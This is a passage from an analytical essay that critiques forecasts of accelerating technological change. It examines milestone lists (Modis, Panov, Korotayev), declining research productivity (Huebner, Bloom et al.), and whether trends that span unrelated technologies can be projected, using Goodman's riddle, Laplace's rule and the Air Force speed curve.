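Which events to merge is a matter of judgement, and the results are very sensitive to that choice. Modis combined nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA, the Second World War and Sputnik into one milestone, dated 1950, and the next milestone was the Internet in 1995. If the atomic bomb of 1945 and the DNA structure of 1953 counted separately, the gap after the bomb would be eight years, compared with 45 after the combined milestone. By Modis's formula, the bomb would add more than five times as much complexity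 as the combined milestone does.

The lists are also not independent of one another. Two of the thirteen come from the same conference volume, and Modis says that the other twelve influenced his own. For the 2025 study he compiled a new set of 128 dates, 25 of them from the chatbot ChatGPT. He wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, but the four scientists he credits with contributions saw his list first, and each suggested only one or two additions. Their suggestions are therefore not independent evidence for the list's overall shape.

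Finally, importance has no unit. Modis assumes that all milestones are equally important, so his "complexity" is simply inversely proportional to the gap before the next milestone. A milestone's complexity can therefore change later, even if nothing about its own history does. Modis had forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) would arrive as a milestone in 2033. When he decided that it had arrived in 2023, the gap after the Internet shrank from 38 years to 28, and the Internet's complexity rose by more than a third.

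Even large changes to the dates hardly affect the shape of the curve. In the 2002 list, speech appeared about 2.2 million years ago and people tamed fire 325,000 years ago. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) reverses the order, dating fire to 700,000 years ago and speech to 300,000 years ago. Both lists fit Modis's curve well.

### Do independent lists agree?

Kurzweil argues in *The Singularity Is Near* that the acceleration cannot be one author's bias, because fifteen lists from different sources show it. Modis, who gathered the data, counts only twelve of the fifteen as independent. He also warns that most of them cover only part of the timescale and that one source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class.

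Andrey Korotayev, a Russian social scientist, made a better test in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He compared Modis's list with one that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled in Moscow at about the same time. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work. Panov relied mostly on Russian publications, and the original version of his list shared no sources with Modis's. The two lists agree closely on both name and date for just one milestone, the origin of life. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

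Yet the two lists produce almost the same curve. Korotayev had serious doubts about how both authors chose and dated their events, and took the lists seriously only when he saw this agreement. He concludes that a simple law has governed evolution on Earth for four billion years.

But the artefact would also produce this agreement. Two authors who disagree about which events mattered may still get the same curve because of something else they share, such as looking back from about the year 2000. Comparing independent lists can rule out one person's quirks but not a bias common to everyone alive at the time.

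The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Korotayev reports an R² of 0.999 for each list, where 1 would be a perfect fit. But if each milestone's age were a random fraction, from 10% to 90%, of the age of the one before, a list as long as Modis's would still typically give an R² of about 0.99. This is because the chart covers so many powers of ten that even a several-fold error looks small. The real lists are more regular than such random ones. Modis's bins may explain part of the regularity in his list, though not in Panov's. People who look for turning points of equal rank at every timescale may also tend to space them evenly.

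### Rival curves through the milestones

Modis never believed that milestones would keep getting closer together. In 2002 he fitted an exponential and a bell-shaped curve to complexity per milestone, with the milestone's number on the horizontal axis instead of its date. The bell-shaped curve describes the growth rate of an S-curve, in keeping with his view that every exponential is the start of an S-curve. It did only mildly better than the exponential in the statistical test, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%.

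The forecasts differed much more. The bell-shaped curve put the next milestone 38 years after the Internet. Modis at first counted from 2000, which gave 2038, but later used 2033, which is 38 years after the Internet's own date of 1995. The exponential predicted gaps of 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years, then ever shorter ones, so that every future milestone would arrive by about 2026.

Almost twenty years later, Modis's *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* noted that none of the milestones the exponential predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. His *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) put the number of missing milestones at five.

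This is a real out-of-sample test, and the exponential did badly. However, Modis, who made the rival forecast, also decided whether a milestone had occurred. A defender of the exponential could have proposed the smartphone as the milestone for 2008. Modis later counted AI as a milestone, which came earlier than his own bell curve predicted. The actual gap of 28 years is about twice as long as the exponential required and about a quarter shorter than the bell curve required, so the bell curve did better but was ten years out.

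Modis responded by fitting a new bell-shaped curve to fourteen milestones, from fire to AI. The curve places the next milestone around 2050–2052. In one version of the list, the gaps since the Renaissance are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The main sign of a slowdown is the repeated 46-year gap, which depends on dating the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to 1949. If the cluster were dated to 1953, when the structure of DNA was discovered, those two gaps would be 50 and 42 years, and each gap would be shorter than the one before.

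The peak of the bell curve also moved, from about 1990 in the 2002 fit to roughly 70% of the way from the Internet to AI, or about 2015, in the new one. In 2002 Modis concluded that humanity was "sitting on top of the world", and in 2025 he wrote that AI's emergence seemed to reinforce that conclusion. A list drawn up some twenty years later moved the peak by about 25 years, as one would expect if the peak's position depends on when the list is compiled.

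Korotayev used real dates on the horizontal axis and measured the rate of change, y, as one divided by the gap to the next milestone. He found that a hyperbola fits much better than an exponential. Leaving out exponents that differ from 1 by about 1% or less, his equations are

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t) for Modis's list

y = 1.886 / (2027 − t) for Panov's list

where t is the calendar year. The first equation gives about one milestone a century in 1829 and one a millennium in AD 29. Its constant has a simple meaning. The gap after each milestone is the time left until 2029 divided by 2.054, so each milestone is about half as far from 2029 as the one before. The invented lists in the table follow the same rule, with 2 in place of 2.054 and the year of compilation in place of 2029.

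The singularity dates are less certain than the fits suggest. If the constant is 2.054, the last three gaps in Modis's list, taken one at a time, imply singularities in 2032, 2003 and 2042. Panov's own method gave 2004 for his list, 23 years earlier than Korotayev's did.

The hyperbola also conflicts with Kurzweil's estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Under Korotayev's first equation, the rate would have taken 64 years to double from 1900 and 14 years from 2000. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil said it might be valid to extend a chart with ordinary dates on one axis and the logarithm of the gap on the other. But only an exponential forms a straight line on those axes, and Modis's list bends sharply.

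Korotayev reads the singularity as a turning point after which evolution on Earth slows down, not as a point where progress becomes infinite. His main reason is that world population followed a similar hyperbola, von Foerster's, with a singularity at almost the same date, but departed from that curve decades before the date arrived. He thinks technological and social change has already begun to slow in the same way. He is arguing by analogy, since both lists end in the 1990s and so contain no evidence of what came later.

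Taken literally, his first equation puts milestones after the Internet in 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Supporters of the forecast can find candidates for those dates, such as mRNA vaccines for 2020, which critics can dismiss as minor. No one can show the forecast to be wrong unless both sides agree beforehand on a rule for judging importance.

### Which technologies get a chart

Lists of technologies have the same weakness as lists of events. Kurzweil's books show many series that rise steeply, including memory chips, disk storage and Internet hosts, but rarely show series that stopped rising, such as aircraft speed. The official speed record for jet aircraft has stood since 1976. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from that year until 2003, and no airline has flown them as fast since.

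Lanier accused Kurzweil of possibly "stacking the deck" in this way. He pointed out that a pessimist could plot Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s, and "prove" that space exploration was dying out. Lanier thought this extrapolation was meaningless, but no worse in kind than Kurzweil's. He was right to distrust the pessimistic forecast, since rocket launches have reached record numbers in the 2020s. He agreed that exponential growth is common, but thought it happens in many separate bursts that run into limits. He noted that dinosaurs grew larger in a kind of arms race, and that no later race in size continued from where they stopped.

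Kurzweil can reply that his claim concerns information technology, which would exclude aircraft. That restriction is reasonable if it is fixed in advance, but disks and memory chips are information technology, and their progress slowed around 2010. Excluding them too would mean choosing the sample by its results.

### What a fair sample would need

For technologies, researchers would have to choose the sample before looking at performance. Sood and Tellis came close to this in seven markets by following every platform technology ever sold in them. A broader study could list everything households and firms spent money on in 1950, draw functions from that list at random, and fix one measure for each, such as the cost of heating a room or the time to cross an ocean. It would keep every series to the end, including the flat ones. The study could then estimate what share of functions improved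 exponentially, whereas a collection of successful charts can show only that some did.

Milestones are harder to choose because someone has to judge their importance. The judges could at least agree on a rule first, such as counting how many people's daily work an event changed within fifty years. That rule would exclude events less than fifty years old, about which memory is most biased. The judges should also work without seeing one another's lists or knowing which curve the researchers hope to find.

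The most direct test of the artefact would be to extract the turning points from general histories published around 1900, 1950 and 2000, and fit the same hyperbola to each set. A real singularity in the 2020s should appear at about the same date in all three fits. If the date instead moves forward by about fifty years from one set to the next, it depends on when the historians were writing.

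## Falling innovation per person and per researcher

*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) uses 7,198 events since 1453, taken from a reference book on the history of science and technology. Huebner divided each year's count by world population and called the result the rate of innovation. It peaked in the nineteenth century and fell throughout the twentieth. Plots of a few dozen milestones by date seem to show the opposite, that history is speeding up.

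Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, used the rate of innovation per person to test whether technology has a limit. If there is no limit, or only a very distant one, the rate should rise exponentially, because each invention gives people more to build on. If there is a limit, the rate should follow a bell-shaped curve that peaks when technology is halfway to the limit, as the growth rate of an S-curve does.

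### Huebner's bell curve

The curve he fitted is

r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²)

where r is the number of developments a year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the year. The population terms make the bell higher and narrower as the population grows, which moves its peak from 1832 to 1873.

Multiplying r by P and summing over all years gives the limit on total developments. Huebner means an economic limit, not a physical one. Engineers could dig a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, for example, but it would never pay. He estimated that humanity had reached 85% of this limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. Since the 7,198 events make up about 85% of the total, the limit is roughly 8,500, which leaves fewer than 1,300 developments still to be made.

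Nobody can check the 2018 figure directly, because "90% of the limit" is defined only by the fitted curve. An indirect test would be to extend the list by the same standard and see whether the new entries are as rare as the curve predicts.

Huebner also divided the number of patents the US Patent Office issued to US residents by the US population. That rate peaked in 1916, or in 1915 on his chart of ten-year averages.

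### Why the total can rise while the rate falls

The table multiplies Huebner's fitted rate by world population.

| Year | Population (billions) | Developments a year per billion people | Developments a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 16 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 16 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6 | 36 |

Between 1873 and 1980 the rate per person fell by more than 40%, but the yearly total nearly doubled because population more than tripled. On the fitted curve, the total peaks about a century after the rate per person. Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, reports Huebner's comparison showing that the present rate, seven developments a year per billion people, is the same as in 1600. The world had about 550 million people in 1600 and produced some four developments a year, compared with about forty in the 1990s.

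To predict how fast technology will change, a forecaster needs the total rate of innovation. The rate per person is relevant to Kurzweil's premise that better tools speed up the making of the next tools. If they do, and nothing offsets the effect, each inventor should achieve more over time.

### Objections to the count

World population is a poor stand-in for the number of inventors. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argues that the people who produce innovations are a declining share of the population. Suppose a million inventors make forty important developments a year in a world of four billion people. If the population doubles and the number of inventors stays the same, Huebner's rate of innovation per person halves, even though the inventors are just as productive.

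His patent figures partly avoid this problem, because they leave out countries where few people had the chance to invent. But the patent rate soon stopped following the bell curve. According to *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005), the rate had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. John Smart, who heads a foundation that studies accelerating change, added newer data and got 95%. By 2019 US residents were receiving about 500 patents a year per million people, compared with roughly 400 at the 1916 peak.

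That doesn't show that Americans have become more inventive. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out that patent laws changed a lot over the period. For instance, US courts allowed many more patents on software and living organisms from the 1980s. Patents per head are therefore weak evidence for either side.

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner's list was arbitrary and had "no basis as a measure of innovation". The criticism is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to Kurzweil's own milestone charts, which rest on much shorter lists. The Adam Smith Institute cites a study in which Huebner's index correlated closely (0.865) with figures from another author's survey of human accomplishment. This agreement makes it less likely that the decline reflects one compiler's quirks, but historians may need decades to recognise which recent work was important, which would make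 any list thin out towards the present. Other choices raise the count for recent years. Huebner notes that the book counts 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions.

Smart's main objection was that much innovation now happens "under the hood", in the computing used to design and make products. A modern car looks like one familiar invention, but it contains thousands of improvements that no chronicle lists. Huebner answered that anything historians of technology fail to notice is probably minor. Computing is a strong counterexample, because most of its enormous gain in price-performance came from improvements too small to be listed individually.

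Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, suggested to Adler that it would be better to track capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He said that only some capabilities had grown exponentially.

### Progress per researcher

Stronger evidence of declining returns comes from a study that does measure capabilities, and divides by the people working on them instead of by everyone alive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity by

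research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

They calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so spending on equipment counts too. The table gives their main results. The figures for chips, crops and economy-wide research effort are taken from Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*.

| Field | Progress | Research effort | Research productivity |
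|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | steady 35% a year | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| US crop yields, 1969–2009 | steady 1.5% a year | up 6- to 24-fold | down about 6- to 24-fold |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | yearly approvals less than doubled | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| US economy since the 1930s | productivity growth slowed | up 20-fold or more | down about 40-fold |

Progress in drugs is measured by the number of approvals, not by a growth rate. Medicine looks better on some other measures. Years of life saved from cancer per research paper fell only slightly, though years saved per clinical trial fell almost fivefold.

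Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher was adding far more transistors to a chip at the end of the period than at the beginning, even though the percentage improvement per researcher fell. Percentages are the right measure for testing accelerating returns because Kurzweil's law requires a rising growth rate.

Chips also look much better after accounting for the speed of their progress, which is the main reason their research productivity fell quickly. Density doubled more than twenty times over the period, and each doubling needed only about 14% more research effort than the one before. Crop yields rose by about 80% in forty years. At the same rate of return, doubling them would take between 8 and 40 times the original effort.

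### A steady exponential that needs more researchers

In Kurzweil's model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to spending on computation. If research effort is the relevant spending, an 18-fold increase should have made chip density grow 18 times as fast, but the growth rate stayed the same. Success did attract resources, as his fourth premise says, but they only maintained the existing growth rate.

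The same figures count against the strict version of the premise about tools. Chip designers had far better software in 2014 than in 1971, and the figures already include the help it gave them. The growing difficulty of the work outweighed that help.

These figures imply an exponent of about 0.8 for chips in the feedback equation, below the 1 that Kurzweil's double exponential needs. The equation implies that if research effort had stopped growing in 2014, the growth rate of density would have halved in about fifteen years. Such a curve is exponential only because an outside input, the supply of researchers and money, is also growing exponentially.

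Growth can continue this way for a long time. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* makes this point in response to readers who took the study as a prediction of decline. But the number of possible researchers is limited. For the economy as a whole, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). If 1% of a constant workforce does research today, at that rate everyone would have to be a researcher within about 86 years.

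### Timing, and what counts as an idea

In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object that Bloom and his colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers that year. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years and partly goes out of date. A new wheat variety may take a decade to reach farmers and then lose its value when a fungus adapts to it.

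The objection is right about the mechanism, but a constant delay does not remove the decline. If research effort grows by 5% a year and takes twenty years to produce results, dividing by the number of researchers twenty years earlier makes productivity about 2.7 times higher, but it still falls by 5% a year. To explain the trend, the delays would have to be lengthening, or knowledge would have to be going out of date faster than it used to.

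The ratio can still mislead when research is expanding very quickly. According to estimates published by the OECD, research productivity fell by 5.2% a year in Germany and by 23.8% a year in China, a rate at which it would halve in about three years. The decline was probably faster in China because the country was catching up with richer ones and building up its research far faster than its economy could respond. Ideas are unlikely to have become scarce that much faster there.

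Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper challenge to the numerator in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They separate two steps that the ratio combines, how research produces ideas and how ideas produce growth. Their data, which link US patents to census records of American firms, show the same divergence as before, with research spending up threefold since 1977 and growth in sales per worker roughly flat.

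But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017, though they fell among publicly listed companies, which earlier studies had relied on. A firm that raised its research spending by 10% gained about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by the 2010s. According to Asterisk, breakthrough patents per research dollar tripled. These are patents whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones, which suggests that others built on them.

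The link between a firm's patents and its growth also held steady, but the growth that patents do not explain declined. Asterisk attributes this decline to markets in which less productive firms keep their customers, so that good inventions spread slowly. Fort and colleagues mention another possibility, that firms now gain less from one another's ideas. That would also weaken Kurzweil's argument, because the feedback he describes depends on each advance helping with the next.

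This challenge is strong for the whole economy but much weaker for chips. Transistor density is a physical measurement, and chip makers adopted each new process as soon as they could make it work, so slow-moving markets can't explain why the same percentage gain took 18 times as much research. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents are only a partial record of ideas.

### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

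Citations seemed to offer another way of judging quality. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that both papers and patents had become much less disruptive. They used an index based on the later works that cite a paper, the paper's own references, or both:

index = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only the references. If A is 60 and B and C are 20 each, the index is 0.4. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so people stop citing them.

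The average disruptiveness index fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 across 45 million papers, and by roughly 80% to 90%, depending on the field, between 1980 and 2010 across 3.9 million patents. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same. The decline was in the rate per paper, as Huebner's was in the rate per person.

Critics traced much of the fall to gaps in the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and C are zero and the index takes its maximum value of 1. Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) found that such papers were more common among older works and attributed the reported decline to them. A fault in the plotting software had kept these papers off the original charts. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains when they are excluded.

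The patent result has a similar weakness. The data omitted references to patents granted before 1976. A patent from 1980 mostly cites those older patents, so the omission made it look more disruptive than it was. Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder calculated that this accounts for 88% of the reported fall, and that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980. Whether papers have become less disruptive is still unsettled, but most of the evidence that patents have no longer holds. These problems don't affect the figures for chips and crops, which don't use citations.

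### Fewer fish or worse fishing

One explanation for falling research productivity, which economists call "fishing out", is that people make the easy discoveries first, so new discoveries become harder as knowledge grows. Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, tested this on US firms and found instead that firms produced more new knowledge when the existing stock was larger. Research productivity still declined over time after they accounted for knowledge and research staff, so they looked for causes in firms' circumstances and found some preliminary evidence.

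They also found that the highest research productivity achieved by any firm had been rising, which would be unexpected if ideas were running out everywhere. The Manhattan Institute, describing earlier work by Anne Marie Knott, says that returns fell in some industries but the most adept companies moved their research into more promising areas.

The rising maximum is suggestive, but it can rise just because more firms are trying. A company leaving an exhausted field for a fresh one is also consistent with fishing out within each field. That pattern could fit Kurzweil's account, because he expects a move to a fresh field when a paradigm matures. But research productivity in chip density fell even though researchers had several generations of new materials and methods to draw on.

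Forecasts depend on why returns to research have fallen. Better management could restore the old returns if firms have become worse at research, but if the remaining problems are harder, only more or better researchers can sustain exponential growth.

### AI as a supply of researchers

Huebner listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again, because he thought the limit could lie in the human brain rather than in technology. If software can do research, the number of researchers no longer depends on the number of people.

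More researchers would raise growth without necessarily raising research productivity. Bloom and his colleagues measure research effort by spending, so money spent on AI counts as effort. To reverse the decline, AI has to lower the cost of a given amount of research faster than ideas get harder to find, by at least 5% a year for the whole economy and 7% for chips. The price of a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling five- to tenfold a year. That is far more than enough if the same capability continues to suffice, but it may not be if each advance needs a more capable and more expensive system than the last.

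AI would also have to do nearly all of the work. Suppose it does 90% of a research project instantly, and the remaining tenth, such as a clinical trial or a season of fieldwork, takes as long as before. The project then runs ten times as fast, and no improvement in AI can make it faster. That is still a large gain, since the economy would otherwise need 43 years to increase its research effort tenfold, at one doubling every 13 years. But the gain would happen only once, and ideas would keep getting harder to find afterwards.

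Acceleration can last only if the research enlarges its own workforce. This is at least conceivable in chips. If each doubling of density let the same budget run twice as many AI researchers, the workforce would double while the next doubling of density needed only 14% more effort, so each doubling would come sooner than the last. This assumes that AI can completely replace chip engineers and that factory costs don't absorb the savings. Better wheat doesn't produce more researchers, so crop science could speed up only by using gains made in computing.

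AI companies have begun to measure how much AI speeds up their own research. But faster research tasks will not show that the decline has reversed unless performance also grows faster relative to total research spending, including spending on computers. If slow adoption holds back the wider economy, as Asterisk argues, many new inventions would do little for growth until firms and customers adopted them.

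## Whether a trend built from unrelated mechanisms can be projected

Rising research effort helps to explain why chips kept improving, but chips are only the last of Kurzweil's five paradigms. A relay closes a metal contact, a vacuum tube controls electrons moving through a vacuum, and a transistor controls a current inside a solid. Knowing the physics of one reveals little about the next. Yet Kurzweil draws one curve through all five paradigms and extends it to whatever technology comes next.

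Philosophers call a regularity projectable if its past instances give good reason to expect further ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to tell which regularities qualify.

### Goodman's riddle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) introduces the problem with two examples. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is evidence that all copper does, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no evidence that the other men are. The two inferences have the same logical form, but the generalisation about copper is lawlike, while the one about the men could only be true by accident. A lawlike generalisation also covers cases that never happen. If a wooden spoon were copper, it would conduct electricity, whereas a stranger who entered the room would not have to be a third son.

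A similar test applies to the joined trend in computing. Suppose nobody had invented the transistor in the 1940s. If the trend is lawlike, some other device would have kept computing near the line, but if it is accidental, computers might have relied on vacuum tubes for decades.

Goodman made the problem harder by inventing the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date, say the start of 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But if all emeralds are grue, any emerald first examined in 2030 will be blue.

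"Price-performance doubles every two years" fits today's data exactly as well as "price-performance doubles every two years until 2030 and then stays flat". The second looks contrived because it mentions a date, but Goodman showed that whether a description needs a date depends on vocabulary. Suppose "grue" means green if examined before 2030 and blue otherwise, and "bleen" means blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with those words would need a date to define green, as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. So a description can't be ruled out just because it contains a switch. This helps Kurzweil a little, since "the speed of relays, then tubes, then transistors" also contains switches.

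Goodman's solution was that people rightly prefer entrenched terms, meaning those they have often used in past projections. Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that this is inadequate. It also helps little with technology, because forecasters had projected rising aircraft speeds for decades before the rise stopped. A forecaster needs a reason other than the curve itself to think that whatever kept earlier devices on the trend will also affect the next one.

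### A cause beneath the hardware

A trend that spans unrelated mechanisms could have a common cause, such as steady investment or tools that help to build better tools, which continues while the hardware changes. If so, a new device should have no lasting effect on the slope, but a change in the cause should alter it.

Computer disks fit this prediction. Kevin Kelly's essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (The Technium, c. 2009) reports that IBM held the growth of disk density to about 25% a year for about 35 years after 1956, while its patents kept profits high. Competitors then began improving faster, and in 1990 IBM set a target of 60% a year. By the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100% a year. Telecommunications is less clear. The cost of sending data halved every 79 months until the United States deregulated the industry around 1993, and every 12 months after that, but a new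 way of sending many signals through one fibre arrived at about the same time.

The defence fails if the same cause operates elsewhere without producing exponential growth. Kelly points out that the top speed of electric motors, the fuel economy of cars and the hardness of steel have not grown exponentially, although the same economy pays for all of them. A general cause such as "investment" would wrongly predict that they had, so a defender has to name a cause specific to computing. The chip industry's rising research effort only kept density growing at the same rate, which also counts against a growth rate proportional to investment.

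Kelly also asked two insiders whether their fields depended on better computers. Rob Carlson, a biophysicist who tracks the cost of reading DNA, mostly credited new methods, cheaper chemicals and running many reactions at once for progress in his field. He thought an end to Moore's law would have little effect, except perhaps on analysing the results. Mark Kryder, chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate, saw no direct relationship between progress in chips and progress in disks. These are only opinions, but they weaken the idea that computers are the shared tool behind every exponential trend.

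If investment is the common cause, the projection depends on spending. A forecaster should then look at who will pay for the next decade of growth, which the curve does not show.

### Many small improvements

Road accidents, cancers and heart attacks have little in common, yet the number of deaths in a large country changes slowly in most years, because a fall in one cause often offsets a rise in another. Technical progress could be smooth for the same reason.

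Suppose a decade's progress comes from n independent improvements, and the contribution of each, measured in doublings, varies by about as much as its average size. The total then varies by about 1/√n of its expected value. If the expected total is five doublings, or a 32-fold gain, a hundred improvements typically give between 4.5 and 5.5 doublings, or a 23- to 45-fold gain. Four improvements typically give between 2.5 and 7.5 doublings, or a 6- to 180-fold gain.

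Averaging therefore predicts smooth progress within a paradigm like the integrated circuit, to which engineers have made thousands of improvements. It does not predict such regular progress when one paradigm replaces another, because the change depends on a few inventions. The calculation also requires the improvements to be independent. When heat stopped clock speeds from rising in the mid-2000s, it affected every chip designer at once, so averaging could not smooth out the effect.

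Averaging also doesn't explain why the average improvement should stay the same size. Kryder suggested to Kelly that it takes a year or two to bring a new product to market, and that almost any engineer can achieve a factor of two improvement in that time, but rarely a factor of five or ten. The trends Kelly collected do double every 8 to 30 months, but he was looking only for exponential trends, and engineers in many other industries launch products every few years without doubling anything.

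### Steering towards the trend

Gordon Moore and Carver Mead, the engineer who named Moore's law, thought that people kept the law going by believing in it. Mead said, "it's not a law of physics, it's about human belief". From the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, published road maps to tell suppliers what performance chip makers would need and by when. Companies expected to lose their customers if they fell behind.

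If steering causes the regularity, the regularity should appear after people adopt a target, and its slope should change when they change the target. Moore described such a change among chip makers, who realised they were introducing a new generation of manufacturing every three years and moved to every two years to get ahead of their competitors.

But some of the trends began before anyone was aiming at them. Kelly dates the exponential growth of disk density from 1956, nine years before Moore's article. When Carlson first published his DNA curves, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence that sequencing costs were falling exponentially. Setting targets can keep a trend regular and change its slope, but it cannot have started these trends. It also cannot overcome physical limits, since clock speeds stalled around 2005 even though chip makers wanted faster clocks as much as before.

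Solar panels became roughly 90% cheaper in the decade after Kelly offered solar cells as another counterexample, which has weakened his argument. He had chosen them because investors badly wanted an exponential trend there and had not got one.

A trend that planners steer can be projected for as long as they can meet their targets, and forecasters can check their plans. But no industry road map guided the change from relays to vacuum tubes, and planners cannot set dates for a device that nobody yet knows how to make.

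### Four successes

A forecaster who accepts none of these defences can still count. Kurzweil's five paradigms give four transitions, and all four succeeded. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula for such cases, the rule of succession. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With four successes in four trials, this is 5/6. If the fifth transition also succeeds, the probability for the sixth is 6/7, and then 7/8 for the seventh. The probability of three more successes in a row is therefore

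5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 5/8

In general, m more successes in a row have a probability of 5/(5 + m), which falls to 1/3 for ten.

The rule assumes that every transition has the same unknown chance of success, that the outcomes are otherwise independent, and that every value of this chance was equally likely before the first transition. The last assumption matters a great deal with only four trials. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to chances near 0 and 1, and yields a 90% chance that the next transition succeeds and a 77% chance that the next three all do. The first assumption is also doubtful, because later transitions may be more expensive or closer to physical limits, though more people may be working on them.

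The result depends on which transitions the forecaster counts, too. The last row of the table is an invented case.

| Transitions counted | Successes | Failures | Next succeeds | Next three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, five paradigms | 4 | 0 | 83% | 63% |
| Computing, with relay machines counted as electromechanical | 3 | 0 | 80% | 57% |
| Computing and particle accelerators | 8 | 1 | 82% | 58% |
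| Computing and four technologies that never found a successor | 4 | 4 | 50% | 16% |

Adding accelerators changes the figures little, because the Livingston plot contributes four successful transitions as well as the failure to stay on the line after colliders. Including technologies that stopped at the first transition lowers the figures much more, but these technologies are the least likely to be charted.

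Laplace's rule is unusable when a technology is chosen because of its long record. Suppose twenty technologies each face four transitions, and each transition independently has a 1/2 chance of success. There is a 72% chance that at least one technology succeeds all four times. Anyone who picked that technology afterwards and applied Laplace's rule would put the probability of another success at 5/6, when it is still 1/2.

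The rule also counts any successor as a success, however late or weak it is. It is a method for people who don't know the mechanism behind what they are counting. Laplace used it to put the odds of another sunrise at about 1.8 million to one, but added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood what causes day and night.

### The Air Force's speed curve

In 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speed of vehicles over time, to convince people that space flight was near. G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, described the curve in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). His version begins with a person walking at 4 miles an hour and continues through horses, ships, trains, aircraft and rockets. Each type of vehicle gets faster and then levels off, while the curve joining them keeps getting steeper. Stine wrote that Air Force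 officers used this curve to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957. In October 1957 a Soviet rocket put the satellite Sputnik into orbit at 26,240 feet (about 8 kilometres) a second, according to the Hudson Institute's *The Sputnik Moment*.

Stine then extended the same curve and found that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 11 kilometres a second in 1969, and no crew since has travelled much faster.

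The 1957 forecast deserves some caution because Stine described it only after Sputnik, although he worked closely with a former head of the Air Force office and was well placed to know. The long history of speed also contributed less to the forecast than it seems. On Kelly's figures, aircraft speed rose from 60 kilometres an hour in 1905 to 1,215 in 1953, doubling about every 11 years. Orbital speed is 24 times the 1953 figure, so at that rate aircraft would have reached it in about 2003. To get 1957, a forecaster had to include rockets, which were already much faster than aircraft. A two-stage American research rocket had reached about 8,300 kilometres an hour in 1949, less than two doublings short of orbital speed.

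In a draft passage from *The Spike*, the writer Damien Broderick (1997) dismissed Stine's curves as lines joining "quite disparate historical trajectories". That description is fair, but it applies equally to the projection that came true, since horses and rockets were just as different in 1957 as in 1982.

### Telling the two projections apart

Without knowing the outcome, someone in 1953 could have asked four questions about each forecast:

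- Does a working device exist whose limits lie beyond the predicted value?
- How many further inventions does the forecast need?
- Who will pay for the next step, and why?
- Does each new device do the same job for the same buyers as the last?

Rocket engineers could answer the first two with a well-known equation:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including the losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, the rocket has to start out about 23 times as heavy as it ends up, which is difficult but possible if it drops its empty stages. To reach 100 kilometres a second, it would have to start out 300 trillion times as heavy. The existing technology could reach orbit but not go much faster, so the 1982 forecast required a new kind of engine that nobody could describe.

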